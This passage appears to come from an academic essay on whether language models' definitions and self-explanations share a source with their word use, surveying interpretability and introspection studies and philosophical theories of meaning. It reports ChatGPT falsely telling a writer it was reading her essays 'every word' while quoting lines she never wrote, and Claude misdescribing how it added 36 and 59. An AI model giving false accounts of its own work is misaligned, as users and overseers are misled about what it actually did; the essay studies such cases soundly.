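A low share could mislead because the word "rowers" is still in the prompt, so later attention heads can use it to compute the sense of "bank" again. To rule this out, the researcher has to stop later tokens from attending to "rowers" and make the same change wherever "bank" appears. A high share could also mislead, because the intervention may have been too strong. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge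 feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user asked which McDonald's food had the most calories, the model named the bridge. An equally strong signal for money could change the definition of almost any word, so the researcher should check that the model still defines "rower" correctly.

No published study seems to have run the full test on definitions, glosses or paraphrases. *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation* (2023) recounts that researchers have trained systems to write definitions since at least 2017, at first from a single vector for each word. They usually compare the results with reference definitions, which measures quality but doesn't show what in the model produced them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) alters internal states and checks what models report. In Pythia 2.8B, the edit put the intended word among the five most likely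 next tokens in 298 of 399 cases. This is good evidence that a report can depend on an internal state that can be edited, but reporting one word is much simpler than defining it.

### Editing the definition of "publisher"

The closest published experiments on definitions work in the opposite direction. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) replaced each concept's definition with that of another concept and checked whether the model changed its judgements about examples. They used 452 concepts, such as "publisher", and 8,767 examples, such as Victoria University Press. If "publisher" is redefined as a very tall building, the model should no longer classify Victoria University Press as a publisher.

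The table gives results (in percent) for definitions taken from a related concept.

| Model and editing method | Accuracy in reproducing the new definition | Old examples no longer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 96.5 | 10.6 |

The change in the fine-tuned Llama-2 extended beyond the exact words it had learned. When Llama-2 wrote definitions freely, GPT-4 judged 366 of them closer to the new version and only 71 closer to the old one. Yet Llama-2 still accepted nearly all the old examples.

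In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025) also checked whether models accept examples that fit the new definition. After ROME edits, Llama-2 reproduced the new definitions with 99.7% accuracy but accepted only 19.5% of the new examples, so it had learned to state the definitions but usually not to apply them.

These experiments show that a definition can change while most of the judgements that should follow from it stay the same, but they are weaker evidence about where an unedited model's definitions come from. An edit might add a new response to "The definition of publisher is" without changing the parts that normally produce the definition, much as the edit about toothache changed the response to particular words. Some old examples may also fit the new definition. Asking whether something "belongs to category publisher" is itself a question about the word, so it isn't a clean test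 of ordinary use. *RelEdit* also leaves out words with several senses, such as "bank", because existing editing methods overwrite the old meaning.

A model that hasn't been edited can also define a concept correctly but fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misclassified about 27% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

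All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Even in these models, the gap between reciting a definition and applying it could arise without separate components, because applying a definition is often harder. Rhyme is especially difficult for a system that processes words as tokens rather than sounds.

### Judgements about a model's own sentences

A model's answers to questions about language can be compared with its own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this for 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical version. They measured the model's preference in two ways:

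direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

For the second measure, Song and colleagues questioned the model about the sentences, using eight different prompts. Some prompts asked about one sentence at a time, while others showed both and asked a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" They ran each two-sentence prompt with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, so that a bias toward answering "1" would cancel out.

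Both measures usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they tended to fail on different pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct measure, while larger ones did better when prompted.

The second experiment used a simpler task, choosing the last word of a text. After "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", the options were "base" and "untrained". It included 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The nonsense and random items had no right answer, so if two models agreed on them, it was not because both were right.

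A match between a model's answers and its own probabilities isn't enough to show that it has special access to them, because the answers of another model trained on similar text might match those probabilities just as well. Song and colleagues therefore correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. The strictest comparison was among the OLMo-2 models, some of which differ only in the order of their training data.

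| Material | Average correlation with other OLMo models | Difference when the model is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs on which models disagreed | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of similar models.

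Comparing near-identical models has limited value because, if two copies assign almost the same probabilities, even a model with perfect access to its own would gain little from it. But privileged access should still have shown up in comparisons with less similar models, after adjusting for similarity, and it did not. Song and colleagues conclude that prompted answers draw on different knowledge from a model's probabilities. Their experiments support this for judgements about grammar and likely words in models without special training. Song and colleagues didn't test definitions or look for the parts of the model that produce either measure, and they allow that larger closed models might behave differently.

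### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "What is 36+59?", a case in which the model's explanation of its own method was wrong. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Combining a sum of roughly 92 with a final 5 gives 95.

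When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The part about the last digits loosely resembles one of the two paths, but the description leaves out the estimate.

A model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Textbooks describe carrying because people add that way, and a model trained to predict such text learns that description as the usual answer to a question about method. Training also adjusts the weights that produce "95", in whatever way makes the right answer more likely. Ordinary next-token training never compares the description with the paths that compute the answer, so the description can be accurate about how people add but wrong about how the model does.

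The same may be true when a model explains that it wrote "are" because "keys" is plural. A gloss such as "the side of a river" doesn't describe the model, so checking that the gloss is correct can't show where it came from.

People also misreport their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. The addition case is only one example, though, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced its answer without identifying the parts that produced its explanation about carrying.

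### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain themselves poorly because training never checks their explanations, checking them should help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the results of experiments on a model's internals. In one task, Qwen3-8B read "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether this would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. In another task, it had to predict what would happen if the researchers removed a hint from a multiple-choice question.

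The table shows how often each explanation of Qwen3-8B was exactly right (in percent).

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training made a large difference, and the model learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But they didn't compare Qwen with a near-identical model on these two tasks, and the results of their third task suggest that such a model might have done equally well.

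The third task was to describe a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. For example, "city names" would be a good description of a direction that is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". On a scale from 0 to 100, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The advantage over Qwen3-8B therefore seems to come from having similar activations, as closely related models do, which fits the pattern that Song and colleagues found.

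Two other studies also report positive results after training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of the answer they would give to a question. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. Song and colleagues object that Binder's team did not control for how similar the models were. Singh and colleagues add that a model could succeed by simulating its own answer, without representing anything about its internal states.

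Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation, because the models couldn't have worked out random numbers from general knowledge in their training text. But they may have stored facts about themselves during training and recalled them, without drawing on the process that produced the choice.

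### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that does not depend on such training. The experimenter added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". The prompt contained no trace of the concept, so a correct report had to come from internal activity. Claude detected some of the injections.

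Singh and colleagues tested whether this means that a model can recognise a change to its activations. They repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected many real injections and raised few false alarms on normal trials, but they often classified these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did no better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models may only have detected that something was unusual. Claude might do better, but the version in the original experiment wasn't available to outsiders.

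Singh and colleagues also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect an injection without identifying the concept. This is the more serious limitation for stated meaning, because a model that detects an injection but can't identify whether it concerns rivers or money doesn't have enough information to define "bank".

Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. In one experiment, models read a text that contradicted a fact they knew, such as the capital of France, and predicted how strongly their activations favoured the known answer. Choosing from three categories, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma-3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained a probe that received only the starting vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It scored 50% and 57% respectively, so the task didn't require access to later activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026)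 describes a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but the model could have worked this out from the text it had just written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a later finding that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

### What each kind of statement has to show

The positive and negative results mostly concern different kinds of statement.

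| The model states | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What a word or concept means | Wang and colleagues; Mancoridis and colleagues | Definition and application can come apart |
| Which sentence or word is better | Song and colleagues | No special access to its own probabilities |
| How it reached an answer | Lindsey and colleagues | Wrong description of addition |
| How a change would affect its answer | Li and colleagues | Often correct after training |
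| What an internal direction represents | Li and colleagues | Often correct after training, but a close relative does as well |
| Whether someone altered its activations | Singh and colleagues | Open models confuse this with unusual prompts |

Only the first row concerns definitions, and none of its evidence comes from altering the parts that let the model use a word. Evidence for introspection doesn't replace such a test, because a definition can share its source with use even if the model can't introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires a model to recognise its internal state before describing it, and doesn't count a direct translation of the state into words. A direct translation would be enough for the definition of "bank" to share its source with the word's use. If the same activity raises the score of both "muddy" and "the side of a river", the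 definition comes from the parts that let the model use the word, even if the model has no information about those parts.

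## What the components imply about where meaning comes from

Suppose a researcher ran the full test on "bank" and found that the same attention heads let a model use the word and define it. She would know which parts of the model produce the sentence "A bank is the side of a river", but not what makes "bank" in that sentence mean the side of a river. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* argues that a word's meaning can't be a brute fact. If "dog" means dog and not proton, it must be because the word has some other property that isn't itself a matter of meaning. Philosophers disagree about which property that is.

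*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but gives its sentences very different meanings. If people wrote the same strings in English* as in English, a model trained on their text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. Every probe, ablation and circuit search would then give the same results for both models. If the models' sentences still differ in meaning, the difference must come from outside the network. But someone who thinks that meaning consists in relations among words has to say that the sentences mean the same. Evidence about components can therefore bear on a theory of meaning only to the extent that the theory places the source of meaning inside the model.

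### Relations among words

Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's example was "sheep", which differs in value from the French "mouton" because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that language models represent meaning this way. They illustrate the idea with invented counts of how often words occur together.

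| Occurs with | dog | cat | bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| paws | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| bark | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| wing | 3 | 2 | 47 |

If each column is a vector, the cosine similarity is 0.61 between "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 between "cat" and "bird". A transformer learns its vectors instead of counting, and adjusts them to the context, but it still learns from the distribution of words in text.

The standard objection to holism is that it makes meanings unstable. If every relation matters, learning one new word changes the meaning of all the others, and two people with different vocabularies never mean quite the same thing by "dog". Holists can answer that similar meanings are enough for communication. Fodor and Lepore (1999) criticize this answer in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Grindrod (2026) explains the problem in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. Two words can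 be close in one semantic space and far apart in another. Someone has to choose a space, and distances within one space don't provide a way to compare it with another.

Grindrod and colleagues reply that researchers can compare a word's nearest neighbours across models. Suppose the five words closest to "dog" are "cat", "puppy", "wolf", "fox" and "pet" in one model, and another model has "horse" instead of "fox". Four of the five match, even if the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating a space moves nearly every word but leaves each word's neighbours unchanged, so only changes in relative distance threaten communication. When Grindrod and colleagues built two small models from growing amounts of text, relative distances changed least for words with frequent and consistent uses.

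This answers the question about comparing models, but the question of which space to use also arises within a single transformer, because each layer arranges words differently. The distance between two senses of "bank", for example, depends on the layer. Closeness also partly reflects a word's form, as Ait Hou and Hwa found. A holist therefore has to specify which relations between words count toward meaning.

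Component experiments can help with that choice. If rearranging a word's neighbours in certain layers predictably changes how the model uses the word, its relations to those neighbours shape its meaning in the way holism requires. Those relations would not carry its meaning in the model if a researcher could scramble them in every layer without affecting the word's use. Finding that grammar and meaning share neurons would not count against holism, because the view concerns relations between words, not where a network stores them.

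No experiment on a model could show that such relations create meaning, since words may occur in similar contexts because they already mean similar things. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. If it is true, a language model would only recover meanings that come from some other source.

### Features as parts of a meaning

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, suggest that "king" may instead get its meaning from the features its vector combines, such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Its closeness to "queen" would then be only a result of those features. Context could add or remove features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly". Grindrod calls this the feature composition view.

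Grindrod argues by analogy that the view doesn't follow from the fact that an autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips will be duplicates. One strip can then help to rebuild several words, but no strip is part of what a word means.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had once defended a theory of this kind, later raised another problem. If the meaning of "red" consists of "colour" and something else, we should be able to remove "colour" and keep the rest. But anything that satisfied the rest would still be coloured, so "colour" is redundant. Features make the problem worse because they vary in strength, and it is hard to say what "king" would mean if its "royal" feature were half as strong. But this variation might also explain why philosophers have found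 so few good definitions, if they were looking for parts that a meaning either has or lacks.

The features researchers have found don't look like the parts of a definition. Grindrod gives an unusually simple example, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, for which only four features in a one-layer model were noticeably active. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that predict "me" or "myself", and one to verbs involving the body. The first is almost the word itself, so the others can add little to its meaning. A random sample of features from a larger model included ones for air conditioning systems and sports injuries, which are far too specific to be general building blocks.

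Larger autoencoders can make this worse. A small one might learn five features: circle, square, red, blue and green. A large one can learn six, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", so that one feature is active where there were two before. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping few features active, even when this doesn't divide a meaning into its parts. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) warns more generally that an overly expressive interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

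To make a better case for decomposition, researchers would need to show that autoencoders of different sizes learn the same general features and that removing "royal" makes a model treat "king" much as it treats "man". The closest result so far is from Bushnaq and colleagues, who found a stable number of weight subcomponents. But some of those subcomponents handle grammar or position, so their stable number does not yet establish a set of basic meanings.

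Grindrod concludes that features do not overturn holism, because they belong to the same network as words, related by similarity to words and to one another, rather than forming a more basic level beneath the words. This view requires features to be countable. But a feature is a direction in a continuous space, where there is always a third direction between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many, and it would be hard to treat them as separate points in a network.

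The argument needs features to be discrete, with gaps between them where nothing meaningful lies. Countability doesn't guarantee such gaps, since the fractions are countable and yet another fraction lies between any two of them. Grindrod finds discreteness plausible because one wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", or between the neighbouring features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. But there are many shades between red and orange, and he allows that the meaning of a word such as "tall" may vary continuously. A researcher could test for gaps by moving an activation in small steps from one feature to another. Abrupt changes in the model's behaviour would support them. A series of sensible intermediate meanings would count against them, and so against the picture of a network of separate points, though meaning could still depend on relations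 in a continuous space.

### An internal model of the world

Relations and features may explain why "car" is close to "vehicle", but they don't connect either word to actual cars. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) separates inferential semantics, which covers relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which connects text to the world. Søgaard argues that language models have both. A model is too small to memorise its training text, so it has to guess, and guessing well requires a world model, by which he means a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations.

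Søgaard's evidence is that the vectors of language models are structured like vectors from other languages, image models and brain recordings. A linear map can often align two such sets of vectors, and researchers have used such maps to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translated pairs. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only relations between words.

That step is doubtful because two networks of words could match each other closely even if neither were connected to anything else, as two maps of an imaginary island can. Matches with images are better evidence because images carry information about how things look. Søgaard himself calls the result weak reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

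A further difficulty, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928, is that almost any two structures can be made to match, given enough freedom in pairing their members. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance in a language model is fixed beforehand, which removes much of this freedom. He also adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's requirement that the match explain why the system succeeds, and cites studies in which models with a closer match performed better.

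Intervention gives stronger evidence than such correlations, and the best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of moves. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, 64 linear probes, one for each square, could read almost perfectly whether the square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When the researchers edited the state of a square inside the model, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so the model was using its representation of the board. Later work found that the model built this representation from many local rules instead of one consistent procedure. One of these rules applied only when someone had just played on a particular square.

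*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets out what such an experiment has to establish. An internal state must carry information about something, the model must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Suppose a model continues "The key on the cabinet" with "are", and a probe classifies its internal state as plural. If changing only that state to singular makes the model write "is", the mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject's number. Researchers could apply the same test to a fact about the world, and a model would fail it if its success didn't depend on the supposed state.

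Experiments of this kind cannot establish what the state is supposed to track, and a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to track something. Millière and Buckner look to the training process that selected the state for an answer. Next-word prediction selects states because they track text, which may not be enough to make them about the world. Mollo and Millière, in work they cite, argue that later training on human ratings can make states about the world because it rewards factual accuracy. If so, two identical states could differ in content because they had different training histories, and examining the finished networks would not reveal the difference.

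### The history of a name

Some philosophers explain reference entirely by facts outside the network. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, builds on Saul Kripke's account of names. On this view, "Paris" refers to Paris because of a history of use passed from speaker to speaker, not because of how a network processes the symbol. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies a similar idea to training text. Although a model receives only strings, the histories of those strings may connect them to things in the world.

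Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell an example in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. If ignorance and error don't prevent Lucy from referring to Peano, they need not prevent a language model from doing so either.

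The main objection comes from Kripke himself, who required a person who learns a name to intend to use it as before. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for this intention, because the model continues the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference without any intention. Both replies are plausible for names already in use, but neither explains how a name could refer when a model invents it, for instance for part of a picture it has made out of keyboard characters, because there is no earlier use to inherit.

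Findings about components could not confirm or refute a purely historical account of meaning. If everything a model had learned about Peano were removed, it would know less about him than Lucy does, but its word "Peano" would still have come from the same text. Søgaard thinks this makes the account too permissive, since a model that had learned only to put capital letters after full stops would also qualify. He imagines two models trained on the same text that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on "slams" and the other, wrongly, on "Benny", but nothing in their histories would justify saying that the first understands better. The example is a stronger objection to a historical account of understanding than to one of reference, because Lucy can refer to Peano without understanding his work.

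Søgaard prefers a mixed account, in which history mainly fixes what proper names refer to, and internal structure fixes what words such as colour terms refer to. Researchers could test the claim about internal structure by changing the relations among a model's colour vectors and checking whether its use of colour words changed accordingly.

### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models have no meaning, because meaning requires intentions that models lack. To show that meaning requires intentions, they describe Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would call her statement false, so her word must have meant the animal she had in mind. The argument extends beyond ambiguous words because any string could belong to countless possible languages,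 and something about the speaker has to tie it to the conventions of one.

The intentions need not be conscious. On this account, an implicit intention is the way an internal concept explains what a speaker says. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and her concept of the animal led her to speak.

This definition makes the second premise partly testable, and one of the reasons Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for it is mistaken. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever sense is meant. That is true only of the starting vector, since later layers can separate the senses when earlier words make the sense clear. If a researcher found that a state for the animal sense led a model to write "bat", and that replacing it with the state for the equipment changed the text appropriately, the model would have something close to an implicit intention as Hattiangadi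 and Schoubye define it. They could reply that a vector, like a string, is open to many interpretations. But so is the activity of Sita's neurons, so they would need to explain what gives her concepts their content.

They also reject the idea that inference alone can ground meaning. A model may follow the rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A and B, and each of them from "A and B". But a switch in an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern of ones and zeros. They hold that the rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B already express something true or false, so finding a circuit for "and" in a model would not change their minds.

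In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that meaning requires less than this and rests on social conventions and the mechanical side of language production. They point out that even people's words can differ from what they have in mind. On this view, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be a true English sentence when Claude produces it, whether or not Claude means anything by it. If they are right, the sentence would keep its meaning whatever researchers discovered about intentions inside the model.

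Their main example is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. Criticising the reply as false seems to require that the reply meant something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute such judgements to what they call ersatz meaning, which readers give a text by in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. A passer-by would do this with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like a sentence. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat can, takes "bat" to mean the animal because only this reading answers the question. This reading is also the most likely to teach the person something true, so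 outputs without meaning could still convey knowledge. Guinzburg could likewise call the reply false on the reading she naturally gave it, so her case is compatible with both views.

Others compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves a particular text, while a model composes new ones. They add that a model trained on English*, a language with the same text as English but different meanings, would have the same weights, so models must respond to the statistics of the text and not its meaning. This is a good argument against the claim that the network detects meaning directly, but it does not show that a new sentence made of English words, and produced for English readers, falls outside the conventions of English.

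### Kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three kinds, each tied to a mechanism. In conceptual understanding, a feature connects different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects features according to facts about the world, as when the bridge feature activates one for San Francisco. In principled understanding, a single circuit replaces many memorised facts.

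Their example of the third kind is a small transformer that learned to add numbers from 0 to 112, with counting starting again at zero after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised the sums in its training set and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could solve nearly all the new ones. Researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. By removing either the circuit that did this or everything else at different points in training, they could track how the general method replaced memorisation.

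This position depends more directly on component evidence than the others do. A feature that responded to only one phrasing would not show conceptual understanding, and a fact that the model could use in only one sentence would not show the second kind of understanding. But the two kinds need not occupy separate components. According to Beckmann and Queloz, MLPs recall both that a cat is a mammal, which is part of the concept, and that the bridge is in San Francisco, which is a fact about the world. The border between concepts and facts about the world is as uncertain here as it is between "Roses are a type of flower" and "Whales are a type of mammal".

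Large models rarely rely on one neat circuit. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude uses one pathway that makes sports in general more likely and another that leads from the name to basketball. Critics object that deep understanding means explaining many facts with a few principles, and a collection of rough shortcuts does not do that. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can hold so little in mind at once, and a network has no such limit.

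The reply explains why a network can rely on shortcuts, but a general principle has the advantage of working in unfamiliar cases. Language models can have a circuit for valid syllogisms and still reject a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms outweigh the circuit. Whether many mechanisms amount to understanding should therefore depend on how well they work together on new material, which researchers can test.

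Even a favourable result would leave the dispute about meaning open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the Othello model's structured internal states do not settle whether it understands anything in the human sense. A sceptic could accept the whole account of rotation on a circle and still deny that the model's "13" means thirteen, and a defender of historical reference could hold that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano even if the model has none of the three kinds of understanding.
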